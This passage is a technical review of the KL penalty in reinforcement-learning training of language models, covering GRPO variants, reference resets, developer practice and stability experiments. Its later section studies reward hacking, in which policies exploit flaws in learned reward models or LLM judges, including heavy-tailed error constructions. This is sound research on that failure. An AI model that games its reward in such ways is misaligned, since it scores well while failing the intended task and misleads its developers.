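On five mathematics benchmarks, GMPO averaged 52.7 percent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 51.2 for GRPO. GMPO averaged 52.6 when it clipped whole outputs instead of tokens, and 52.3 without clipping. The geometric mean seems to matter more here than where the clipping happens, though the differences are small and each model answered each question only once.

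Zhao and colleagues left the reference penalty out of both GMPO and GRPO but measured KL from the starting model. GMPO stayed closer to the starting model than GRPO did and had higher entropy. Steadier updates can therefore reduce total drift in practice, but they don't put a limit on it, because nothing in the objective refers to the starting model.

CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025 for its M1 model, clips the weight on a token's gradient instead of the objective:

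$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t\text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\right]$$

The operator sg ("stop gradient") makes the training software treat the clipped weight as a constant. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has doubled in probability since the rollout and the upper limit is 1.28. PPO's clipping gives that token no gradient, while CISPO keeps pushing its probability up with a weight of 1.28. CISPO therefore limits each token's contribution to an update but doesn't stop updates from moving its probability further, so it restrains drift less than the clipping it replaces.

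A ratio is also an odd measure of how much a policy has changed, because the same limits allow much larger changes in probability for likely tokens than for rare ones. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token at probability 0.9 can fall by 0.18, while a token at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO, 2026) replaces the ratio test with a limit on an estimated divergence between the policy and the rollout policy, such as KL or total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). Its simplest form treats every position as a choice between the sampled token and all other tokens, so total variation is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

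With a limit of 0.05, the token at 0.9 could fall only to 0.85 before losing its gradient, while the one at 0.01 could rise to 0.06. This protects against large shifts in probable tokens and gives rare ones more room. But the limit resets every round, so a token can still go from probability 0 to 1 in twenty rounds.

### Replacing the reference model during training

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but changes the model it is measured against. DeepSeek-R1's training replaced the reference model every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's longest-running experiment with resets, which trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model also covered in NVIDIA's ProRL paper. The team reset the reference when validation scores dropped, progress stalled or the KL suddenly rose, rather than at a fixed interval.

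Their recipe combines GRPO's KL term with two of DAPO's components, Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling. The clipping limits are 0.2 below and 0.4 above, and β is 0.0001, with the KL estimated by k3. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The training set held about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Each round normally sampled 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the probabilities before sampling, and then made four updates. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks of continuous computing, in eight successive runs:

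| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, without the instruction-following data | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Outputs suddenly grew longer, as the model repeated answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for outputs that don't end properly | Somewhat shorter outputs, then a plateau |
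| 6 and 7 | 32 outputs per prompt, two hard resets | Longer outputs and better scores |
| 8 | Length limit doubled to about 16,000 tokens, back to 16 outputs per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

A "hard reset" replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's state, including its momentum. When the team extended run 1 without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. The reset evidently helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new reference model from that of clearing the optimizer's state, and several later resets coincided with other changes.

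The final model improved on the starting one by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The detailed results section gives slightly higher figures for three of these, including 15.7 for mathematics. Some of the gain in logic puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in a box instead of the tags the checker required.

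Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that other teams dropped the KL penalty because they started from base models, which have to change a great deal to learn long reasoning. Their own starting model could already reason at length, so they thought it made more sense to stay near it. In short comparisons, entropy fell quickly under plain GRPO without a penalty, and adding any one of the KL term, Clip-Higher or an adaptive entropy bonus slowed the decline. They chose the KL term and Clip-Higher together because the entropy bonus needed a carefully chosen target. They also found that tightening the lower clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy but gave worse results.

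Those comparisons support using some form of entropy control, but they don't show that the full recipe needed its KL term, since none of them removes that term while keeping Clip-Higher. The KL coefficient is also so small that, for a token that has become more probable than in the reference model, the KL term subtracts at most 0.0001 from an advantage that is typically around 1. For a token that has become less probable, the KL term matches the advantage only when the reference model gives the token about 10,000 times the policy's probability. The team reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss during training, but with this coefficient that would seem to require rare tokens with enormous ratios, which k3 weights very heavily.

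The Skywork team started from a larger model in the same DeepSeek family and reached the opposite conclusion about the penalty. In their second stage of training, a KL term with β = 0.001 pulled the policy back toward the original model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. That coefficient was ten times NVIDIA's, and Skywork had not reset the reference at the start of the stage. A reset would have brought the KL to zero, and the penalty would no longer have pulled the policy toward the original model.

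After the reference model is reset, the penalty no longer counts any of the earlier drift, good or bad. It pulls the policy toward a model that may already have picked up unwanted behaviors. As in iterative GRPO, nothing then limits the total drift from the original model.

### Other measures of distance

Yuan and colleagues keep the fixed reference and replace KL with other members of the Bregman family. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ and measures how far φ at one distribution lies above its tangent at another:

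$$D_\phi(p\,\|\,q)=\phi(p)-\phi(q)-\langle\nabla\phi(q),\,p-q\rangle$$

Taking φ(p) = Σ p log p gives KL, and φ(p) = ½Σp² gives ProbL2, which is half the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities, ½Σ(p − q)². In other variants, a small neural network defines φ, with either random initial parameters or ones found by an evolutionary search that took 180 training runs. Because q is the frozen reference model, all these penalties directly limit total drift, at least when their coefficients are large enough.

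The two penalties treat rare tokens differently, though. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the policy has raised this to 1 percent. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the KL is 0.082 while ProbL2 is only 0.0001. So at equal coefficients, ProbL2 barely penalises the policy for producing tokens that the reference model would almost never write, and discouraging such tokens was one of the original reasons for having a penalty.

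Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on school-level mathematics and short Python programs, updating a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, ProbL2 scored 86.7 percent and the neural versions about 85, compared with 81.2 for Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty and 77.7 for the untrained model. These are averages over three random seeds with standard deviations below 1 point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

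A weaker penalty might explain some of it. The KL baselines used a coefficient of 0.01 and the neural versions 0.0001, and the main comparison has no run without a penalty. The original Dr. GRPO had none, so the baseline is not that method as Liu, Chen and colleagues published it. Yuan and colleagues write that all group-based methods use KL, which overlooks DAPO. (The "DAPO" in their references is a different method with the same acronym.)

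The advantage was also much smaller outside mathematics. On MBPP, the benchmark of Python problems that matched the training data, the new penalties scored between 60.1 and 60.8 percent, and KL scored 59.8. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, ProbL2 and KL tied at 62.1 percent, and both neural versions did worse.

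## Who still uses the penalty, and what does it do to accuracy and stability?

Most open recipes that followed DAPO have no KL penalty against a fixed reference model. Developers who keep a KL penalty use a very small coefficient, replace the reference model during training, or set the strength separately for each kind of task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these settings for their leading models, so the evidence on current practice comes only from open models.

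### What developers report

According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards to let the model move further from its starting point, while Kimi kept it for stable training. The developers' reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 confirm that both dropped it, but the paper's summary is too broad for one model and too narrow for the other.

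*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes an algorithm based on GRPO, "excluding the KL loss term", for training reasoning in mathematics, code and science, but gives no reason for the exclusion. The objective for the next stage, which trains the model to search the web and fix software, has no KL term either. A further stage uses GRPO to train general behaviour with rules and human and AI feedback, but the report does not specify whether it includes a penalty. The older arguments for a penalty would apply most strongly to this stage, so it is safer to say that GLM-4.5 dropped the term for reasoning than that it dropped it altogether.

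The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 without a KL penalty even where the reward did not come from a rule, which goes further than Ackermann and colleagues suggest. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning covered about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and that a language model judged some of the outputs.

Training does not seem to have suffered without the penalty. This last stage raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores on 13 of 17 benchmarks, including IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where its score went from 28.3 to 41.6 percent. Scores fell on the other four, including AIME 2024, where the drop was from 74.6 to 71.6 percent. The team stopped training the 32-billion-parameter model at 750 steps for its first release, later continued to 2,300, and found that performance was still improving slightly.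 There is no matching run with the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty would have helped or hurt.

Most work on models that use tools while reasoning has followed DAPO in removing the KL term. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, removed it and adopted DAPO's other changes for a model that writes and runs code while solving mathematics problems. The model's outputs on hard problems averaged 24,000 tokens and about 27 calls to the code interpreter. The objectives in *rStar2-Agent* (2025), for a similar kind of model, and in MiniMax's CISPO also have no KL term.

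| Model | Date | KL term | Coefficient | Training tasks | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Kept, with a new reference every 400 steps | 0.001 | Reasoning | Stability, with room to explore |
| DAPO | March 2025 | Dropped | 0 | Mathematics | Long reasoning takes the model far from its start |
| Skywork-OR1 | May 2025 | Dropped | 0 | Mathematics and code | The term pulled the policy back and accuracy stalled |
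| NVIDIA's 1.5B model | July 2025 | Kept, with occasional resets | 0.0001 | Mathematics, code, science, logic, instructions | Slower loss of entropy, and a start that could already reason |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | Dropped for reasoning | 0 | Mathematics, code, science | None |
| AgentMath | 2025 | Dropped | 0 | Mathematics with a code interpreter | Follows DAPO |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Dropped | 0 | Mathematics, code, instructions, chat | More freedom to leave the starting model |
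| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Kept, with a corrected estimator | Varies by domain | Several domains | The best strength differs, and mathematics may need little or none |

In practice, these developers disagree over whether to apply a weak, temporary restraint or none. None of them reports holding a model to its original starting point with a coefficient close to GRPO's original 0.04. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's model used coefficients of 0.001 or less, and both updated the reference model as the policy changed.

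A team that never considers the KL penalty may simply use its library's default. TRL's default coefficient was 0.04 when Vojnovic and Yun examined it in 2025, while verl's guide to DAPO turns the penalty off. Results reported for "GRPO" without further detail may therefore come from training with a fairly noticeable penalty or with none.

### The cost of a second model

To compute the penalty, the training software has to run every sampled output through the reference model and record the probability of each token. It never updates the reference model, so it stores only that model's weights, usually at two bytes per parameter. That comes to 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 64 gigabytes for one with 32 billion.

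The policy needs far more memory than the reference model. With AdamW and a common mix of numerical precisions, the policy's weights, gradients, high-precision copy of the weights and two running averages take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters. The reference model therefore adds about an eighth to the memory for training. That can be too much for a team whose model barely fits on its GPUs, though software can move the reference model to CPU memory while it is idle.

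The extra pass through the reference model usually adds little time. It takes about a third of the arithmetic of a full training update, which also computes gradients, and generating the outputs takes much longer than either. In experiments on the MATH benchmark with eight GPUs, Ackermann and colleagues measured an average of 7.4 seconds for generation and 60 milliseconds for the update. If a reference pass took a third as long as the update, or 20 milliseconds, it would lengthen such a step by about 0.3 percent. By comparison, Lian found in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) that DAPO's dynamic sampling added more than 25 percent to the time per step.

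LoRA, a method that freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters, removes nearly all of the extra memory the penalty requires. Switching off the added parameters recovers the starting model, so no second copy is needed.

It would be a more serious problem if the penalty held back learning. Ackermann and colleagues write that in practice it slows training and may not improve performance, and the Skywork team saw accuracy stall with a coefficient of only 0.001. With a coefficient that small, the theoretically optimal policy still answers correctly almost every time, so the optimum doesn't explain these results. But a real network learns through many small updates to shared parameters, and a pull toward the old model can cancel some of that progress long before the network gets close to the optimum.

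As a compromise, Vassoyan and colleagues suggest relaxing the penalty on critical tokens, the few that largely determine whether an answer is correct (*Ignore the KL Penalty!*, NAACL 2025). They tested this on a small model doing arithmetic, where a single digit can decide the result. Critical tokens are harder to identify in advance in open-ended reasoning.

### Accuracy with and without the term

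Few published experiments change only the KL term, and most of these use small models. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school-level math problems, with a rule that rewarded correct answers and the required format. They used a version of Dr. GRPO with one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.1 percent without a penalty and 44.2 percent with one. These are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.2 points, so the gap is much larger than the variation between seeds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 72.9 percent without the penalty and 72.4 percent with it, a difference too small to mean much.

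The 8-point loss is better evidence about the chosen coefficient, β, than about penalties in general. As β approaches zero, training becomes nearly the same as training without a penalty, so a well-chosen penalty should never do much worse than none. At 0.5 billion parameters, either the chosen β must have been too high for test accuracy, or any penalty strong enough to have a noticeable effect must reduce accuracy. Testing a range of β values can show which is true.

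Lian used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown number puzzle at several values of β, the KL penalty coefficient. Accuracy was highest at 0.0075 and 0.01, and clearly lower at 0.04, the original GRPO setting. Weaker penalties produced larger gradients, but lowering β below 0.0075 did not improve accuracy further.

It is plausible that a broad range of penalty values is harmless and the highest value is harmful. This would also fit the GSM8K result if the penalty there was fairly strong. But Lian doesn't report the number of seeds, and the differences in results among the lower values could easily change in a second run.

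Lian's highest scores came from a version of DAPO without dynamic sampling. After training on Countdown alone, the model scored 53.3 percent on GSM8K and 30.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of reasoning and knowledge across many subjects. The model trained with GRPO scored 50.8 and 28.2 percent, and the untrained model 48.4 and 25.8. DAPO also differs from GRPO in its clipping and in how it averages the loss, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the KL penalty alone. Lian also mentions using an entropy bonus as an alternative to dynamic sampling. If the DAPO runs included it, they differed further from the published algorithm.

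The result changed when Lian sampled only two outputs per question. The model trained with DAPO and no penalty performed poorly, moved far from its earlier policy and wrote much shorter answers. When one of the two outputs is correct and the other is wrong, their advantages are always +1 and −1, so a lucky guess on a question the model nearly always fails counts as much as a success on one it solves half the time. Lian suggests that a stronger penalty can compensate for this noise. Sampling more outputs also helped, and in his GRPO runs most of the improvement came from increasing the number from two to four.

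A penalty can also look useful merely because it limits the effect of bad training. *Where to Look* (2026) tests a model that explores a scene until it reaches a target viewpoint and then has to decide to stop. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded 24.8 percent of the time. Single-turn GRPO reduced this to 15.0 percent at β = 0.05 and to 9.4 percent with the weaker penalty, β = 0.01. An error measure for stopping rose from 2.4 percent to 10.9 and 23.5 percent, respectively.

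The stronger penalty gave the better score, but both runs did worse than the model before training. A very large β would presumably have brought the score back to about 24.8 percent by keeping the model almost unchanged. When training makes a model worse, a better score from a stronger penalty is no reason to prefer a strong penalty elsewhere, because the problem is what the model is learning.

### Collapse under a rare reward

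The worst failure without a KL term occurred in models far smaller than any in the table. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained two-layer transformers from scratch to reverse strings of zeros and ones, with a reward only if the entire output was correct. The model sampled 8 outputs for each of 100 prompts, and GRPO then trained on that batch four times before sampling again.

The penalty in this experiment had a coefficient of 0.04 and measured divergence from the rollout policy. The usual penalty keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, but a model trained from scratch has no earlier version worth staying close to. The table shows the share of strings with at least one mistake after training.

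| String length | Error with the KL term, percent | Error without it, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | above 95 |
| 10 | 50.4 | above 95 |

A second set of runs, apparently with the same settings for GRPO, gave errors of 9.6 and 78.1 percent at length 7. Individual figures can therefore vary by about 10 points between sets of runs, but the gap between the two versions is much larger. In an ablation with 20 seeds, GRPO without the KL term ended above 99 percent error at length 10. Kaddour notes that its error rose during training, so the model was getting worse rather than just failing to learn.

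Rewards were rare at the start. An untrained model gets a string of length 7 right about once in 128 attempts and a string of length 10 about once in 1,024. At length 7, about 6 percent of groups of 8 contain a correct output, so a batch of 100 prompts has about six groups that GRPO can learn from. At length 10, it has fewer than one on average. If a group has only one correct output, that output gets an advantage of +2.65, and GRPO then updates on it four times in a row. Both versions used clipping, which did not prevent the collapse.

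The KL term pulls the policy back toward what it was at sampling, mainly through the groups that failed. These groups contribute nothing on the first pass, but their KL term takes effect once the successful groups have changed the policy. Kaddour tested this by removing the loss for every group whose outputs all had the same reward, in runs with strings of length 8 and groups of 32. Average error over 30 seeds rose from 6.3 to 29.7 percent.

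DAPO's dynamic sampling also discards such groups but refills the batch. Deleting their loss without refilling, as in the experiment, leaves only a few groups to determine the update. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DAPO's filter would be as harmful, though it suggests that the discarded groups are more useful than the filter implies.

Repeated training on one batch may matter more here than the rarity of rewards. A penalty measured from the rollout policy has no effect when each batch gets a single pass with one update. Kaddour ran GRPO with a single pass per batch, at length 8 with groups of 32, and it finished at 4.3 percent error. If each pass was one update, that run was equivalent to GRPO without a KL term, and it learned the task. With the penalty active, error was 37.6 percent with two passes per batch, 6.3 percent with four and 1.1 percent with sixteen. This erratic pattern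 suggests the penalty was far from a complete remedy.

Kaddour's own method builds a similar restraint into its target. It raises the probabilities of the better outputs in a group by a set amount and then trains the policy to match:

$$q_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_i)\,e^{u_i}}{\sum_j\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_j)\,e^{u_j}}$$

Here u is the reward, standardised as in GRPO. The target is the ideal optimum of the older recipe, restricted to the sampled outputs and with the rollout policy as the reference. If one of 8 equally probable outputs is correct, its target share of the group is about 0.75, and the gradient vanishes once the policy reaches that share. At length 10, this method reached 7.4 percent error, but error exceeded 99 percent when Kaddour removed the rollout probabilities from the formula.

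These results may not apply to large language models. A model with billions of parameters that has already learned to write and reason rarely starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving most of its training problems, and a developer can leave out the problems where it does. Kaddour also trained two language models, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, but did not compare GRPO with and without a KL term on them. On a graph-colouring task, GRPO scored near zero for 300 steps with Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.81 with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The description of the set-up mentions a KL penalty only for GSM8K, so the failure with Qwen3-1.7B may have occurred without one, and nobody tested whether adding it would have helped.

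### When runs needed the term

In the runs that broke down without a KL term for reasons other than a faulty reward, the updates were unreliable. Kaddour's models trained repeatedly on a few successes, and Lian's groups of two gave a very noisy baseline. Shah and colleagues trained asynchronously on outputs from an older policy, and even a KL coefficient of 0.005 prevented instability.

DAPO avoided much of this without a penalty, by sampling larger groups, using each output only once and filling every batch with groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. Olmo 3's training also removed groups with identical rewards and refilled the batch. Teams that train this way have less need for a penalty to pull the model back toward the reference model than teams that can't generate large groups or fresh data.

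In Kaddour's experiments, a very recent version of the policy was a sufficient anchor for this purpose, so the anchor doesn't have to be the original model. Better clipping or fewer updates per batch might have the same effect as a KL term without requiring a reference model.

Whether a run needs the penalty also depends on the quality of the reward, because a stable run can still learn the wrong thing. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using a small language model to judge answers instead of a rule. Without a penalty, the model's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent. With one, it rose to 55.5 percent. Yet Olmo 3 mostly improved when trained partly on a judge's scores with no penalty, so a judged reward doesn't always require one. The need for a penalty presumably depends on how easily the policy can exploit the judge and how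 much of the training relies on the judge's scores.

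## When the reward is a learned model or an LLM judge, does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

One of the original arguments for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy close to the outputs the reward model was trained on, where its scores should be most accurate. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as formatting or an authoritative tone dominate the score. This leads to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well on the training reward without doing the intended task.

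The argument is weaker for an LLM judge, a general language model that grades outputs by following a prompt, because nobody trained the judge specifically on the reference model's outputs. The penalty can help only by keeping outputs close to the reference model's fairly ordinary text, which a judge presumably grades more accurately than strange text.

### True reward against distance

Testing the argument requires a measure of true reward, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 percent of these labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Only one of their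 experiments used a KL penalty.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gold score is back where it started at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The gold score then peaks at a KL of about 20 nats and returns to its starting value at about 148. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. Reducing b to 0.3 in this example moves the peak to about 106 nats, so a distance that is safe with one reward model can be far past the peak with another.

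In their one experiment with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues put the penalty in the reward and varied its coefficient. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without a penalty. They compare this to early stopping, since stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL would have produced the same gold score. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

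Early stopping is still useful, because it can prevent the decline after the peak. But to choose β well, a developer has to know roughly where the peak is, and in practice there is no gold model to find it with. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty at only one combination of model sizes and warn that the result may depend on other training settings. PPO's own limit on each update slowed the drift in every run, so they compared that limit alone with the limit plus a penalty.

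Gao's curve also appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it, with GPT-4's preferences as the true reward, to methods that train the policy directly on preference data. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall of the true reward is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the policy learns about them only through M pairwise comparisons. With a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

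$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit. If p is 0.01, for instance, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful budget from 5.3 to 9.9 nats. A hundred times as many labels therefore doesn't even double it.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well. They selected the best of up to 8,192 samples from a fixed model, or reweighted the samples as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, without any reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than such selection for the same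 gain, so a KL budget in nats for one method doesn't apply to the other.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

KL measures how much the probabilities of outputs change, regardless of how good those outputs are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can therefore fail entirely to prevent reward hacking when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x.

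Their construction picks a high threshold t and shifts the policy so that outputs with a proxy reward X above t have a total probability of c/t. This raises the average proxy reward by about c or more, because an event with probability c/t now pays at least t. The KL is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

where P(X > t) is the probability of such outputs under the reference model. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows the KL needed to gain about 10 points of proxy reward, for a heavy tail and for a light one.

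| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after the shift | KL if P(X > t) = 1/t³ (heavy) | KL if P(X > t) = e^(−t) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percent | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 percent | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy is almost identical to the reference model. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't have gained much true utility, so nearly all of the extra reward is error. Raising c can make the proxy reward arbitrarily large.

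The result assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is normal for language models, and that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of true quality. But it proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL than to find one.

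Judge scores from 1 to 5 and rewards of 0 or 1 don't meet the second assumption, because a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. A learned reward model has no built-in limit on its score, so it could meet the assumption. Even then, GRPO's standardising would weaken the effect, because no advantage in a group of 8 can exceed 2.65, however extreme the reward. Dr. GRPO doesn't standardise rewards, so it lacks this protection.

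Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found no clear signs in either that rare outputs receive enormous scores. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1 percent of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out such outputs.

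They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. A penalty would then only hold the policy back. Gao's curves fall after the peak, so at least one of these conditions must have failed there. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of true quality, since a reward model may overrate features that people dislike. A KL penalty is most useful when errors are light-tailed but not independent, because with light tails a small KL limits how much true quality can fall.

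### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues propose an alternative to the KL penalty that doesn't measure distance from a reference model. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward. If two outputs mean nearly the same thing, their true rewards should be similar, so a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one.

They turn this into a bound. Let L be the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance between outputs, and let P be the probability that two sampled outputs lie within a distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards more than K apart. With s for the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference, the reward model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

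$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

provided K is greater than Lδ. For example, if K = 3, Lδ = 0.1 and a tenth of pairs are of this kind, the excess is at least 0.037. Fewer sharp jumps among the policy's outputs therefore remove one source of error.

To steer training away from sharp peaks, they penalise the squared size of the gradient. At the exact top of any peak the gradient is zero, but noise keeps training slightly off the top. Suppose the policy is 0.1 away from a peak with curvature 1. Its gradient is 0.1 and the square is 0.01. At the same distance from a peak with curvature 100, the gradient is 10 and the square is 100, so the penalty is 10,000 times as large. Each update takes four steps:

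1. Sample outputs, score them and compute the gradient g₁ of the loss as usual.
2. Move the network's parameters a tiny distance ε along g₁, the direction in which the loss rises.
3. Compute a second gradient g₂ at this point, using the same outputs and rewards.
4. Restore the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε instead of g₁.

The difference between the two gradients measures how quickly the slope is changing, and γ sets the weight given to that difference. Ackermann and colleagues use ε = 0.001 and shift only the weights in the network's main layers, not those in the embedding and output layers. In their MATH runs, the second gradient added about 90 milliseconds to each update, which is little compared with the time needed to generate the outputs.

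The case for this method rests on its experiments, because the theory behind it is only weakly linked to language models. The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens, and there is no obvious distance between two texts. It also assumes that the true reward changes gradually. In arithmetic, "72" and "73" are almost the same text, but one may be right and the other wrong. A reward can also be flat but wrong. If a judge overrates every long answer, for example, the policy can settle on a broad plateau of long answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage hacking in such a case, though they didn't observe it.

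### Summaries and instructions

Ackermann and colleagues first compared a fixed KL penalty with resetting the reference model, usually every 200 steps, on the task of summarising Reddit posts. As in Gao's design, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the preference data and evaluated the results. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated higher than a reference summary.

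| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four models, and they seem to do more than weaken the penalty. Each round of training multiplies the ideal policy's probabilities by another factor of e^(r/β), so k rounds lead to the same optimum as a single round with β/k. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 on the smaller Pythia model. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering β gradually during training also helped, but less than resets did.

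Two policies can thus earn the same proxy reward but differ greatly in true reward, depending on how they were trained. Within each round, the size of the gradient jumped after the reset and later declined, and the reward model's error declined with it. This is consistent with the idea that resets lead training to flatter regions, though a correlation within runs doesn't prove that flatness causes the lower error.

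They tested all four options on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for the reward model and also judged the trained policies, so its preferences served as the true reward. The figures are again win rates, in percent, against reference responses.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
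| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

These results suggest that a penalty does more than early stopping. Every run, including the one without a penalty, was stopped early based on its win rate during training, yet the penalty still added between 4 and 9 points. The difference from Gao's result may come from the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping never restrained the policy and the unpenalised runs had no explicit restraint. They also tuned the strength of each method, trying KL coefficients between 0.03 and 0.15 for the fixed penalty, far above the 0.001 or less that developers of reasoning models have used.

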